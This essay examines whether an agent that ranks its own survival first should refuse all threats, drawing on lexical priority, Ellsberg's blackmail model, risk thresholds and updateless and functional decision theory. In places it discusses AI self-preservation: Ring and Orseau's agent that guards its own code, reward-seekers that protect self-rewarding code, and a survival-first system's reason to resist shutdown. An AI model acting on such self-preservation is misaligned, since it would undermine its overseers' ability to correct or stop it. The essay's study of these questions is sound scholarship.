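# Whether refusing all threats can serve an agent that puts staying alive first

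## Survival as a first priority, threats, and policies

If an agent values its own survival above its other goals, anyone able to kill it can use that power to get other things from it. Tobias Baumann gives an example in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Alice wants to make money but cares more about survival, and Bob threatens to kill her unless she gives him money. Baumann uses the example to introduce surrogate goals, which an agent adopts so that threats target something harmless. The example also raises the simpler question of whether Alice should pay.

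If Alice pays, she concedes, meaning she does what the threatener demands. Conceding seems natural for someone who cares most about staying alive, but if others learn that Alice pays, they may make the same demand. One proposal is therefore that she adopt a refusal policy, a standing rule never to concede to any threat, whatever the stakes. Whether such a rule could suit her depends first on how much more she cares about survival than about money.

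### Lexical priority

"Even more" could mean that Alice puts a very high price on her life, or that she gives survival lexical priority, meaning that any gain in survival, however small, outweighs any loss of money, and money only breaks ties. The name comes from the dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) defines the ordering in the same way for lists of numbers, with the first entry that differs between two lists determining their order.

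Suppose that Alice has three ways to spend the coming year.

| Option | Chance of death | Expected money | Expected money minus (chance of death × $100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000% | $500,000 | −$500,000 |
| B | 1.000% | $900,000 | −$100,000 |
| C | 0.999% | $0 | −$999,000 |

With lexical priority, Alice ranks C first because it has the lowest chance of death, and the missing $900,000 does not count against it. A and B have the same chance of death, so she ranks them by money and puts B second. If Alice instead treats death as a loss of $100 million, the last column gives her ranking, and C drops from first to last.

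Setting the cost of death above $90 billion would correct the ranking in this table by putting C ahead of B. But if the gap in the chance of death between B and C were a thousand times smaller, the cost would have to exceed $90 trillion. Since the gap can always be smaller, no finite cost gives the lexical ranking in every case.

The mathematical reason is an assumption called continuity, one of four from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule of maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of a single number attached to each outcome. Given a good, a middling and a bad prospect, continuity requires that some gamble between the good and the bad one be exactly as attractive as the middling one. An Alice who prices death at $100 million satisfies this, because she finds a sure $500,000 about as good as $900,000 with a 0.4% chance of death. An Alice who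 gives survival lexical priority has no such point of indifference. If she can have $500,000 in perfect safety, she will refuse the $900,000 if it carries any chance of death, however small.

Shakerinava and colleagues turn this attitude into an axiom, which they call "Safety First". It says that adding any positive chance of the critically unsafe outcome to a safe prospect, however good, makes it worse than every safe prospect, however poor. They build on a theorem that Hausner proved in 1954. Without continuity, the other three assumptions still allow preferences to be represented numerically, but this may require a list of numbers, compared lexically, instead of the single number used in expected utility theory. For an agent with a single unsafe outcome, two numbers are enough, the probability of safety and the expected reward. In their illustration, an agent with four moves left passes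 up a high reward on one side because the other side is safer. From a different square, where both sides are equally safe, it goes for the reward.

Giving survival lexical priority still leaves open what exactly comes first. Alice might minimise her total chance of death over a stated period, such as a year or a lifetime. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) formally defines the corresponding survival probability for an agent that takes a particular action now and then follows a given policy until the end of the period. The paper counts running out of resources as death. To minimise her total chance of death over the year, Alice should accept an operation that carries a 0.1% risk of death today if it removes a 2% risk later in the year.

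A stricter version of "survival first" forbids any act that carries some chance of death. That rules out the operation, but also nearly everything else, even staying in bed. It doesn't help Alice choose once Bob has drawn a gun, because paying and refusing both carry some risk. A looser version lets her ignore chances of death below a threshold, say one in a million, and pursue money freely when the risk is that low, though any particular threshold needs a justification.

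Both of these alternatives work as constraints, because Alice looks for money only among the acts that pass a test. Shakerinava and colleagues compare lexical ordering with constrained decision problems, in which an agent maximises one quantity while keeping others within limits. They show that optimal policies under lexical ordering keep many convenient properties of ordinary reward maximisation that optimal policies under constraints lack. Unlike these alternatives, minimising the total chance of death also ranks Alice's options when none of them is safe. From here on, "survival-first agent" therefore means an agent that gives its own survival lexical priority and, unless stated otherwise, minimises its total chance of death over a stated period.

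*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an agent whose only goal is to survive. The paper starts from AIXI, an idealised learner that no real computer could run. AIXI weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Ring and Orseau then place the agent's own program inside the environment, which can read and overwrite it. Their survival agent counts as alive only while its code is identical to its original code. It receives utility 1 at each step when this is true and 0 at any other step, and it maximises the expected sum over a fixed number of steps ahead.

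Ring and Orseau also consider an environment with two actions. Action 1 leaves the agent alone, while action 0 deletes its program for one step and restores it at the next. Once the agent finds it probable enough that it is in such an environment, it never tries action 0 again, so it never finds out if the danger later disappears. They remark that an environment that controls the agent's code can use changes to the code as a negative reward, and a person in Bob's position could do the same.

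The survival agent differs from Alice in two respects. First, it has no second goal, so Bob could direct its actions but could not take anything else it values. Second, it maximises the number of steps in which its code is intact, whereas Alice minimises the chance of dying before a certain date. It therefore prefers a late death to an early one and loses very little from a brief deletion. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent can end up behaving like this even if survival is not its official goal. In a simplified case, a reward-seeking agent that can give itself the maximum reward signal only has to protect its own code, so its best behaviour is the same as the survival agent's.

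### Threats, warnings, offers and natural dangers

Bob's demand is a threat in the sense Schelling uses in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980). A threatener declares that, if the other party does not comply, he will do something he would then prefer not to do. Killing Alice would bring Bob no money and might bring him a life sentence, so if she refuses he would rather walk away. Schelling's example is a person who threatens to blow up himself and his companion unless the companion closes the window. The companion will not believe the threat unless the speaker has somehow left himself no choice, so threateners look for ways to bind themselves. They may hand the decision to someone who would enjoy carrying out the threat, or arrange matters so that backing down would publicly mark them as cowards.

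Schelling prefers the word "warning" when the speaker would want to do the harm anyway. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway, but one who says that he will shoot is making a threat.

The line between the two matters for a refusal policy. Suppose Alice has seen Bob commit a murder, and he tells her to leave the country or he will kill her. Killing her would benefit him by silencing a witness, so he doesn't need to commit himself to doing it. Most people would still call this a threat, but a reputation for refusing doesn't help Alice. The reasoning behind the policy is that nobody gains by threatening an agent known to refuse, and this is true only if carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off.

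The demand becomes a trade if Bob instead owns the only dose of a drug that Alice needs to survive, and asks for all her money in return. She still lives if she pays and dies if she does not, as when he held a gun, but the two cases differ in what would have happened without him. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off. Both definitions need a baseline, a course of events against which to measure "worse" and "better".

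Philosophers disagree about which baseline to use. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article shaped the modern debate, distinguished what would normally be expected to happen from what morality requires. He imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does, and who one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer when compared with what would normally happen, but a threat when compared with what morality requires. Nozick used the baseline that the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat. Kiener reports objections to both Nozick's account of the two baselines and his reliance on the recipient's preference.

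The moral baseline is a poor guide for a rule meant to discourage threats. It is more useful to ask whether Bob would have left Alice alone if he had expected to get nothing from her. The slave owner would have kept beating the slave even if he expected to gain nothing, so a slave who refuses on principle suffers another beating without preventing any.

Even that question can be hard to answer. Bob may have bought up the drug and kept other sellers away because he expected Alice to pay. The philosopher Zimmerman, whom Kiener discusses, holds that an offer can coerce if the person who makes it actively prevents the other from being in a better situation. Baumann also warns that it is quite difficult to tell threats from trade that benefits both sides. Alice dies for lack of medicine if she mistakes the sale of the drug for a threat, but if she mistakes extortion for a sale, she pays and her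 refusal policy has no effect.

Natural dangers can force the same choice without anyone making a threat. Suppose a storm will sink Alice's boat unless she throws her cargo overboard. Kiener notes that almost all theorists assume only a person or group can coerce, not mere circumstances. This distinction matters for a refusal policy because a reputation for keeping her cargo would not make storms rarer, so a policy that covered storms would only drown her.

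The policy may also cover more threats than its supporters want. Schelling's account of threats includes most of those that organised society uses to try to prevent crime. If Alice literally refused every threat, she would have to defy the courts as well as Bob.

### The same encounter as an act and as part of a policy

Once the demand is clearly a threat, Alice can use act-level reasoning and ask which act is best now that Bob has made it. Two chances matter for the encounter itself. The execution risk, e, is the chance that Alice dies because she refused this threat. It is below 100%, since Bob may be bluffing, lose his nerve or miss. The concession risk, q, is the chance that she dies from the threat or its effects even though she paid. It is above zero, because Bob may shoot her anyway. Schelling points out that a robber who takes a hostage needs a convincing way to commit to returning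 the hostage without exposing himself to identification or capture. Bob faces a similar difficulty after Alice has paid, because she can describe him to the police.

Suppose Alice has a 20% chance of dying if she refuses Bob's demand (e) and a 1% chance if she pays (q). If she puts survival first and considers only this encounter, she pays, even if Bob wants everything she owns. If Bob often killed people who paid him, q might exceed e, and then she would refuse.

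In policy-level reasoning, Alice chooses a rule before Bob or anyone else has approached her. She looks for the best rule across all situations, counting how the rule affects which situations arise. The meeting with Bob is only one possible event, and it may happen under one rule and not under another. The risks e and q still matter, but she also needs the threat rates. The rate n_C is the number of threats she should expect in a year if others know that she concedes, and n_R is the number if others know that she refuses. Others must know something about her rule for it to deter them. Baumann observes that the kind of threat someone makes depends on his beliefs about the target's goals, which may be wrong.

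Act-level reasoning can include later consequences. The survival probability in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* covers an action now and everything that follows it, so Alice could use it to account for the chance that paying Bob today will bring other threateners next month. But the calculation starts after Bob has made his threat. It therefore leaves out the threateners a refusal policy might have kept away before today, and the chance that the policy would have kept Bob away too.

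Under updateless decision theory, which applies policy-level reasoning to all choices, an agent should follow the policy that looked best from its prior beliefs, even after learning which situation it is in. Baumann notes that such an agent doesn't need to rewrite its own goals to behave usefully, because it gives whatever response the best policy calls for. If refusal had looked best to Alice in advance, she would refuse Bob when e is 20% and q is 1%. An act-level reasoner who wanted the same reputation would have to bind herself beforehand, much as Schelling's threateners do.

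Some argue that Alice should pay, because refusing raises her chance of death whenever e is larger than q, and an agent with her priorities may not accept a higher chance of death for the sake of any lesser good. Others argue that she should refuse, because she would face far fewer threats if everyone knew that she never paid, which could lower her total chance of death.

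## The case for conceding to every credible death threat

Once Bob has made his demand, Alice can no longer choose a year in which he leaves her alone. Judging each act separately, she therefore concedes whenever the concession risk q is lower than the execution risk e.

Alice will pay whenever refusing is more likely to get her killed, however small the difference in risk and however large the demand. If refusing carries a 1.0001% chance of death and paying carries a 1% chance, she will give up everything she owns to avoid the extra one-in-a-million chance of dying. The threat is credible in the sense that matters here as long as e exceeds q, even if Bob is unlikely to shoot. If he would kill her after only 5 out of 100 refusals, e is 5%, which is enough whenever q is lower.

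If paying Bob encourages others to threaten Alice, the added danger to her life counts towards q, while any loss of money or pride comes second. Bob's guilt doesn't change the comparison either. Once he has drawn his gun, he is the same kind of danger as a storm, and Alice would throw her cargo overboard to survive a storm.

### Ellsberg's game and the critical risk

Most people would accept some risk of death to keep other things they value, so whether they give in to a threat depends heavily on how likely the punishment is. Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968, from a lecture given in March 1959) models the encounter as a game in which the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept that choice or punish it.

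Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* retells one of Ellsberg's examples, a 1958 bank robbery in New York. A grey-haired woman passed the teller a note saying she had a glass of acid to throw at him and two men in the bank. The teller saw a glass of colourless liquid on his ledge and handed over $3,420. He had to judge how bad the punishment would be, and how likely she was to carry it out if he resisted.

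Ellsberg's main result combines the two judgements. For any set of payoffs there is a critical risk, the highest chance of punishment at which the victim would still rather resist than comply. Casselman calculates it for a victim who suffers no damage if he resists and goes unpunished, 20 units if he complies, and 100 if he resists and is punished. Subtracting each figure from 100 gives payoffs of 100, 80 and 0.

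If p is the chance of punishment, resisting is worth 100 × (1 − p) + 0 × p on average, and complying is worth 80 for certain. The two are equal when p is 20%. The victim should resist if punishment is less likely than that and comply if it is more likely. With R for the payoff from resisting unpunished, C for complying and P for punishment, the general formula is

critical risk = (R − C) / (R − P).

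The numerator is what the victim saves by resisting without being punished, and the denominator is what he loses if the threatener punishes his resistance instead of ignoring it. Making death worse lowers P, which increases the denominator without changing the numerator.

| Payoff if punished (P) | Critical risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| −900 | 2% |
| −99,900 | 0.02% |
| −999,900 | 0.002% |

In the last row, the victim complies as soon as the chance of punishment passes 1 in 50,000. As P falls further, the critical risk approaches zero but stays above it while P is finite, so a victim who places any finite value on his life, however high, will defy some threats. An agent that gives survival lexical priority has no finite P, and if complying is perfectly safe, its critical risk is exactly zero.

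Paying Bob is not perfectly safe, so the formula needs q as well. Complying is then worth C with a chance of 1 − q and P with a chance of q, and the critical risk becomes

((R − C) + q × (C − P)) / (R − P).

With q at 1% and P at −999,900, this comes to about 1.002%. As death gets worse, the figure approaches q. This is the rule from the start of the section, that a survival-first agent concedes whenever e is above q.

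This result helps Bob, because threateners usually have trouble making a threat believable when carrying it out would hurt them. Ellsberg lists four ways to make such a threat more believable. A threatener can bind himself irrevocably or put up a forfeit that he loses by backing down. He can also leave the victim unsure which choice would be rational for the threatener, or he can appear irrational or actually be so, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was. A victim whose critical risk is 20% may need a good deal of such persuasion before he gives in, but Alice will give in if refusing Bob seems even slightly more dangerous than paying him.

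Low critical risks also make threats less risky for the people who make them. If Bob expects a life sentence for killing Alice, a threat he would carry out after only one in 5,000 refusals exposes him to that sentence far less often than one he would carry out after every refusal. A survival-first Alice who can safely give in yields to both. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, which discusses what leaves a target open to extortion, includes a similar ratio: what the target could gain by refusing, compared with what he could lose. For Alice, no gain from refusing can make up for any added chance of death.

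This calculation leaves out an earlier stage of extortion. In the diagram in *extortion and trade negotiations*, the threatener first decides whether to make a threat, and the victim would have been better off without one.

### What Bob can demand

Bob can demand anything that still leaves Alice less likely to die if she concedes than if she refuses. He can take her savings and her house, but if he also takes the money for her medicine, he raises q, her chance of dying if she concedes. Once q reaches e, her chance of dying if she refuses, paying no longer makes her safer, so she keeps her money.

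Within that limit, Bob can demand that Alice take risks as well as give up property. If e is 20% and Bob orders her to carry a package past armed guards, which would bring her total chance of dying to 15%, she carries it. If he later makes his threat twice as deadly, he can send her on errands with a 39% chance of death. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares extortion to bargaining over how much the target will give up to stop the threatener from acting. Bob can bargain for everything Alice has except what she needs to stay safer than if she refused.

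Complying with some demands would make Alice helpless. If Bob tells her to get into his car, obeying may make him less likely to shoot her on the spot but more likely to kill her later where nobody can see. She should refuse if q, counted over both stages, is higher than e. This is still act-level reasoning, and she could respond differently to a different demand from Bob the next day. Bob therefore has a reason to make compliance safe, because a more convincing promise to release her unharmed lets him demand more.

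### Whether every chance of death should count

So far every chance of death has counted, however small. Suppose a stranger writes to Alice that he controls a weapon in orbit and will kill her with it unless she sends him her savings. She thinks the claim is absurd, but she cannot put the chance at exactly zero.

Pascal's Mugging is a similar puzzle. A stranger with no visible means of keeping his word promises or threatens something so enormous that even a minute chance of it outweighs the money in the victim's wallet. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses the proposal that people should ignore sufficiently improbable possibilities. The mugger has to name astronomical stakes because the usual victim maximises expected value. Alice puts staying alive first, so a threat to her life is enough.

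It doesn't quite follow that she must pay. Sending the money is dangerous too, since she might have to drive to the bank or might attract other criminals, and these dangers could easily be more likely to kill her than the orbital weapon. When e is this small, Alice may not know whether it is above or below q. But she would have to decide by comparing two tiny chances of death, without considering the loss of her savings.

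*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) begins its case against strict priorities with three ways to treat a risk to the higher-priority good. The first lets any chance above zero override lesser goods, which Huemer calls absurdly demanding because almost every act carries some risk. The second lets only certainty override them, so the priority has almost no effect, because almost nothing is certain. Alice could defy Bob's gun on the ground that he might miss. The third ignores risks below a threshold.

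*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2017) sets out and tries to solve three problems that a defence of strict priorities has to deal with. One is the problem of permissiveness, which comes from treating the higher good as infinitely valuable. If death has a value of minus infinity, then a 20% chance of death and a 1% chance both have an expected value of minus infinity. Alice's options would then be equally good, and she could either refuse Bob or pay him.

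Lee-Stronach replies that the problem lies in the infinite value, not the priority. He instead gives each option a list of finite expected values and compares the lists lexically, as in Hausner's theorem. In his example, an official who puts pedestrians' safety above passengers' satisfaction is deciding whether to raise a speed limit. Suppose pedestrians have a 5% chance of being careless under either limit, and carelessness would do harm of 1,000 under the higher limit and 2 under the lower one. The expected harms are 50 and 0.1, so the official keeps the lower limit, although neither is free of risk. Alice's comparison between 20% and 1% works in the same way, and the act-level argument still holds.

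The problem of risk remains. In a second version of the example, the chance that pedestrians will be careless is 0.1% under the higher limit and 45% under the lower one. The expected harm is now 1 under the higher limit and 0.9 under the lower, so the official must still keep the lower limit, however much passengers would have gained from the higher one. Critics think some chances are too small to matter this much. Lee-Stronach agrees that the official may ignore possibilities that are improbable enough compared with the alternatives. With a threshold of 1 to 99, the official ignores the 0.1% chance and raises the limit.

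Thresholds create the agglomeration problem, because a possibility can fall on one side of the threshold when the official considers it alone and on the other when she combines it with something else. She might think it likely enough that pedestrians will be careful on weekdays, and likely enough that they will be careful at weekends, but not likely enough that they will be careful all week. Lee-Stronach notes that any threshold can produce this problem, with or without lexical priority. His remedy is to separate the possibilities before applying the threshold, with "careful on weekdays only" and "careful all week" as different entries, so that the official has a single list and gets a single answer.

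This works for one decision when all its possibilities are considered, but Huemer's version of the problem involves two decisions. Two acts can each carry a risk just below the threshold, so that each is permissible whether or not the agent performs the other, while together they carry a risk above it. Such cases violate a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". A better list of possibilities for each act would not help, because the risk of each act alone is already below the threshold.

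### Negligible risks and how to divide them

Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, takes up Lee-Stronach's proposals and examines more closely what makes a risk negligible. In his main example, a friend has a headache and the nearest painkillers are a short drive away, but the drive has a tiny chance of killing someone. If lives take strict priority over headaches and every chance counts, nobody should make the trip. With a threshold, the driver ignores outcomes whose probability falls below it, rescales the remaining probabilities to total 100%, and then compares the options in the usual lexical order.

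Alice can use the same method on her letter. If she ignores chances of death below one in a million, she can disregard the orbital weapon and keep her savings. She doesn't need a refusal policy to do this, and it doesn't matter whether anyone knows how she would respond. Refusing all threats seems attractive partly because it lets an agent dismiss far-fetched ones, but a threshold alone does that. A threshold doesn't help in Bob's case, because the 20% chance is far above any plausible threshold.

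A rule of ignoring risks below some threshold is difficult to apply because the size of a risk depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. Smith imagines a pile of 10 million identical-looking pills and a threshold of 1 in 5 million. If one pill is poison and the rest are painkillers, the chance of handing a friend the poison is 1 in 10 million, which is below the threshold. If ten pills are poison, the total chance is 1 in a million, which is above it, but the chance of picking any particular poison pill is still 1 in 10 million. Someone who lists the ten as separate outcomes can therefore ignore all of them. Someone who lists all 10 million pills separately has to ignore the painkillers too, and has nothing left to base a decision on.

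Lee-Stronach avoids that collapse by comparing each outcome with the most likely one, which always stays in the list. Smith objects that dividing outcomes more finely can still change which ones fall below the threshold, and so change the advice. He proposes a second notion of risk, which he calls normic. An outcome has a high normic risk if it would be normal, meaning it would need no special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver and a sound car would need one, but picking a poison pill at random from a pile that contains some would not, however large the pile. Dividing that outcome by pill doesn't lower its normic risk, because picking one particular pill needs no more explanation than picking any other.

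Smith doesn't discuss threats, but his account distinguishes Bob's threat from the letter-writer's rather well. Nobody would be puzzled if Alice defied Bob and he shot her, but her death by a weapon in orbit would need a long explanation. She may therefore ignore the letter but must take the gun seriously, even without estimating how likely either threat is to be carried out.

However, a clever threatener could exploit this account. Bob might bring the pile of pills with him and threaten to force one, chosen at random, down Alice's throat if she refuses to pay. On Smith's view, the risk of drawing a poison pill is never negligible, even at one in a billion. So as long as the dangers of paying are abnormal enough to ignore, Alice should hand over everything she owns to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of death. Smith also admits that his account could class a fairly probable outcome as negligible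 if it would be abnormal enough. He suggests a more demanding threshold when the stakes are high, and leaves a full solution for later. And since he holds only that people may ignore negligible risks, Alice would not be making a mistake if she paid the letter-writer anyway.

### Strict priorities as a safeguard

Giving survival a large but finite weight may seem simpler than giving it strict priority, given so many difficulties. The most favorable argument for keeping strict priorities comes from AI safety. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes training AI systems with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much value they might produce.

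If an AI system concludes that it should kill millions of innocent people, it is far more likely to have gone wrong than to have found something its designers would want if they understood the situation. A well-drafted prohibition should therefore improve the system's behaviour, even though the designers cannot foresee the reasoning it would block. Barrington also expects that a system under such a constraint would not replace humanity with beings that turn resources into happiness more efficiently. It could explore its surroundings without trying disastrous acts, and it could have a duty not to interfere when people want to shut it down.

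Barrington's constraints are very different from Alice's priority. They protect other people from the system, and one of them would make it accept its own shutdown, which a system that put its own survival first would have a reason to resist. So the argument supports giving some considerations strict priority over others, but it doesn't support putting survival first.

Part of it does carry over to Alice. If she concludes that she should defy a man with a gun, she might suspect a mistake in her reasoning before acting on it. A strict rule against raising her chance of death would protect her from clever bad arguments, including ones for refusing threats, but it would block good arguments just as firmly.

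Barrington also answers the charge that strict priorities make an agent easy to exploit. Economists and philosophers use "value pump" arguments to show that an agent that breaks the rules of expected utility can end up certain to be worse off by its own standards. Barrington replies that an agent with absolute duties doesn't judge its acts by outcomes alone, so when it gives up value to keep a duty, it has done what it thinks it ought to do. Alice can say much the same. If she hands Bob her house and cuts her chance of death from 20% to 1%, she has given up something she cares about less for something she cares about more. By her own ranking she chose correctly, though an onlooker may call it exploitation. She would have grounds for regret only if handing over the house had made her more likely to die.

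Barrington does not want the priority to be completely strict, though. He objects that, on views that ignore small probabilities, an agent whose options all carry serious risks must take the smallest risk, however much good that gives up. Suppose two acts both carry a high risk of killing someone, and the slightly riskier one would also cure billions of headaches. Barrington thinks the agent should not choose between them based on the tiny difference in risk. His agents round the expected seriousness of each violation to the nearest step on a scale, and use ordinary value to choose between acts that round to the same step.

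In Alice's case only one life is at stake, so rounding the expected harm amounts to rounding the chance of death. Suppose she rounds to the nearest tenth of a percentage point. If refusing carries a 1.0001% chance of death and paying carries 1%, both round to 1.0% and she keeps her money. If refusing carries a 20% chance instead, she pays. Rounding therefore removes the most extreme part of the act-level case, in which she gives up everything to lower her chance of death by one in a million. But some small differences still count. If paying carries a 1.04% chance and refusing carries 1.06%, the figures round to 1.0% and 1.1%, and she pays whatever Bob asks.

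Rounding small risks down to zero has another drawback, which Barrington accepts. In one example, Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the next chamber to fire is loaded, pulling the trigger would kill her, but not pulling it would let many other people die. If it is empty, pulling the trigger would only frighten her. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill, but a 1% risk rounds to zero, so he should pull the trigger to save the others. Yet if he knew whether the next chamber was loaded, he should not pull the trigger in either case. His choice breaks the sure-thing principle, which says that if an act is right whether or not something is true, it is also right when one doesn't know. Barrington thinks this is reasonable for an agent whose duty depends on how much risk it is taking.

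### When the threatener chooses the risk

Bob can adjust his threat to the risks Alice ignores, whereas the road to the pharmacy doesn't become more dangerous because drivers ignore its dangers. If he learns that she disregards any chance of death below 1 in 10,000, he will arrange for refusal to carry a chance of 1 in 5,000. As long as the danger of paying stays below her threshold, she will hand over whatever he wants. The threshold protects her from cranks and from people who don't know about it, but Bob can get around it with little effort. Raising it to 1% would make his task harder, but Alice would then be seriously risking her life for the sake of money.

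Risks below the threshold also add up. Suppose Alice ignores any risk below 1 in 10,000, and in one year she refuses 1,000 threats that each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing her. Her chance of dying that year is 1 − 0.99995^1,000, or about 4.9%. Over 40 such years, her chance of dying would be about 86%. Huemer makes a similar point about criminal trials. A court that convicts whenever the chance of innocence is small enough may be careful in each case, but over many cases it is virtually certain to punish some innocent people.

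So it matters a great deal whether the threshold applies to each act or to the whole policy. If it applies to each act, Alice may refuse all 1,000 threats and keep her money. Together, those refusals give her a 4.9% chance of death, which she would never accept in a single gamble for the same sum. She is also no longer a survival-first agent in the sense used here, because she does not minimise her total chance of death over the year. She would refuse even if nobody ever heard about it, so her refusals do not depend on deterrence and do not support refusing Bob.

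If the threshold applies to the whole policy, the 4.9% chance of death is almost 500 times the limit of 1 in 10,000. To refuse 1,000 threats a year and stay within that limit, Alice could refuse only those with a chance of death below about 1 in 10 million. That is close to counting every chance of death, so she would again concede to nearly everyone whose threat was worse than the concession.

Alice might face fewer than 1,000 threats, however. Suppose that her refusals were well known and only one such threat arrived in the year. Her total risk from refusing would be 1 in 20,000, well within the limit, and she could keep her money. Whether a refusal is acceptable therefore depends on how many others go with it. A threshold for the whole policy helps the case for refusal if refusing makes threats rarer and weakens it otherwise.

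An agent might split one forbidden risk into many permitted ones, so Barrington suggests a compromise in which the agent rounds risks more finely once it has already taken some. For Alice, this would work like a yearly limit on risk. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 and each refusal carried a risk of 1 in 20,000, she could refuse two threats and would have to concede to the next 998. Threateners who understood this would wait until she had reached the limit by refusing others.

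Lee-Stronach's method for choosing a threshold supports judging the whole policy. He rejects a single figure for all situations and recommends the threshold that gives the best expected results when followed as a rule, with the higher good considered first. For Alice, that is the threshold with the lowest total chance of death, which depends partly on what threateners do once they learn what she ignores. If she accepts this as a reason for ignoring some threats, she is already judging a rule by its effect on how people treat her, and she could hardly object to judging a rule of refusing Bob the same way.

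## The case for refusing every threat

Before Bob threatens Alice, he has to decide whether a threat is worth making. Let g be what he gains if she concedes, c what it costs him to carry out the threat if she refuses, and p the chance that she concedes. If he always does what he threatened to do, a threat pays only if

p × g > (1 − p) × c,

which is the same as p > c / (g + c).

Suppose Bob threatens to kill Alice unless she gives him $100,000, and he would pay $900,000 to avoid the prison sentence he would get for killing her. On average, he gains from the threat only if the chance that she concedes is above 90%. If he could demand $8.1 million, any chance above 10% would be enough. So the more Alice owns, the more confident others must be that she will refuse if they are to be deterred from threatening her.

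Bob can also make threats cheaper by carrying out only a few of them. If he kills after one refusal in 5,000, each refusal costs him $180 on average, and a demand for $100,000 is profitable as long as Alice concedes more than about 0.18% of the time. She will concede far more often than that if she judges each act separately and paying is safe.

If an agent is known to refuse every threat, p is zero. Bob then gains nothing by threatening her, however large his demand, and he loses something on average if he sometimes carries out his threats. If he never carries them out, he loses very little by threatening her, but he doesn't endanger her either.

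### Choosing a policy before the threat arrives

Alice can take advantage of this only if her way of making decisions lets her refuse. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) examines the difficulty in a problem called counterfactual blackmail. An AI system has grown rich by trading shares. A researcher who can predict its behaviour perfectly from its code has written a virus that would crash the market, costing the system and the researcher at least $150 million each. The virus stays dormant for a day after its release, and only a payment of $100 million from the system can stop it. The researcher will release it only if almost sure of being paid.

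A researcher who cared only about average gains would need a chance of payment above 60%, by the profit condition. A system that follows causal decision theory, which recommends the act with the best effects, is almost certain to pay, because once the virus is out, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million. The researcher can foresee this and releases the virus.

Updateless decision theory considers the same problem in a different order:

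1. List the policies. A policy gives a response to everything the agent might observe. Here the only observation that matters is the blackmail message, so the policies are to pay or to refuse when it arrives.
2. Work out which situations each policy brings about. If the system would pay, the researcher predicts this and releases the virus. If it would refuse, the researcher predicts that too and leaves it alone.
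3. Score each policy using the beliefs the agent held before it observed anything. Paying loses $100 million and refusing loses nothing.
4. Follow the winner. If a message ever arrives, the system looks up its response and refuses.

Soares and Fallenstein call this policy selection. They argue that an agent that selects policies can always imitate one that updates on what it sees, because "do whatever looks best given the evidence so far" is itself a policy. An agent that updates cannot always imitate one that selects policies. Policy selection therefore never does worse when judged from the starting point, and in the blackmail problem it does $100 million better. Even causal decision theory would recommend, in advance, building a system that refuses, and would have an existing system pay for a chance to bind itself.

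The theory began with Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. Every program that calls the algorithm receives whatever output it returns, including any program that someone else runs to predict it. The algorithm should therefore choose the output whose consequences across all these programs best satisfy its preferences.

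In counterfactual mugging, one of Dai's examples, a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. An agent that starts with $100 and would pay ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. One that would refuse keeps its $100 either way. Once the coin has landed heads, paying brings no benefit, but an agent running Dai's algorithm still pays because it continues to count the tails case. An agent that refuses blackmail likewise continues to count the cases in which no demand was made because it would have refused.

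Dai's first version chose the response to each observation separately, so the responses could clash. In an example from LessWrong's entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses either $10 or $20. It receives the money only if it would have chosen the same amount had the coin landed the other way. The first version might choose $10 in both cases, while the revised version compares complete policies and always chooses $20.

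"Alice refuses and Bob leaves her alone" is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing only their own strategy. Bob would lose money by threatening a refuser, and Alice loses nothing by being ready to refuse threats that never come. If Bob's threats are binding, "Alice concedes and Bob threatens" is also an equilibrium. Game theorists usually discard the first because they require each planned response to be the best one at the moment it is needed, a condition called subgame perfection. Paying would be Alice's best response to an actual threat, so they don't count her refusal as rational. According to LessWrong, dropping this condition is part of the idea of updateless decision theory.

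### Mechanical blackmail and functional decision theory

Policy selection alone does not protect an agent whose blackmailer learned about it long ago. In a variant that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, the researcher has a copy of the system's original code, and the system can rewrite itself to refuse blackmail before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. A system that follows causal decision theory treats the copy as separate from itself, so it concludes that nothing it does now can change what the researcher learns from the copy. If it expects the copy to turn down the rewrite and attract the blackmail, it would pay up to $49 million to avoid being rewritten, because refusing would cost it $50 million more than giving in.

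It overlooks that the copy faces the same choice and reasons the same way. If the system accepts the rewrite, the copy does too, so the researcher foresees a refusal. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) build a theory around this kind of connection in *Functional Decision Theory*. They compare an agent and an accurate model of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, both show 7336. It would make no sense to imagine one correctly giving a different answer while the other still gave 7336.

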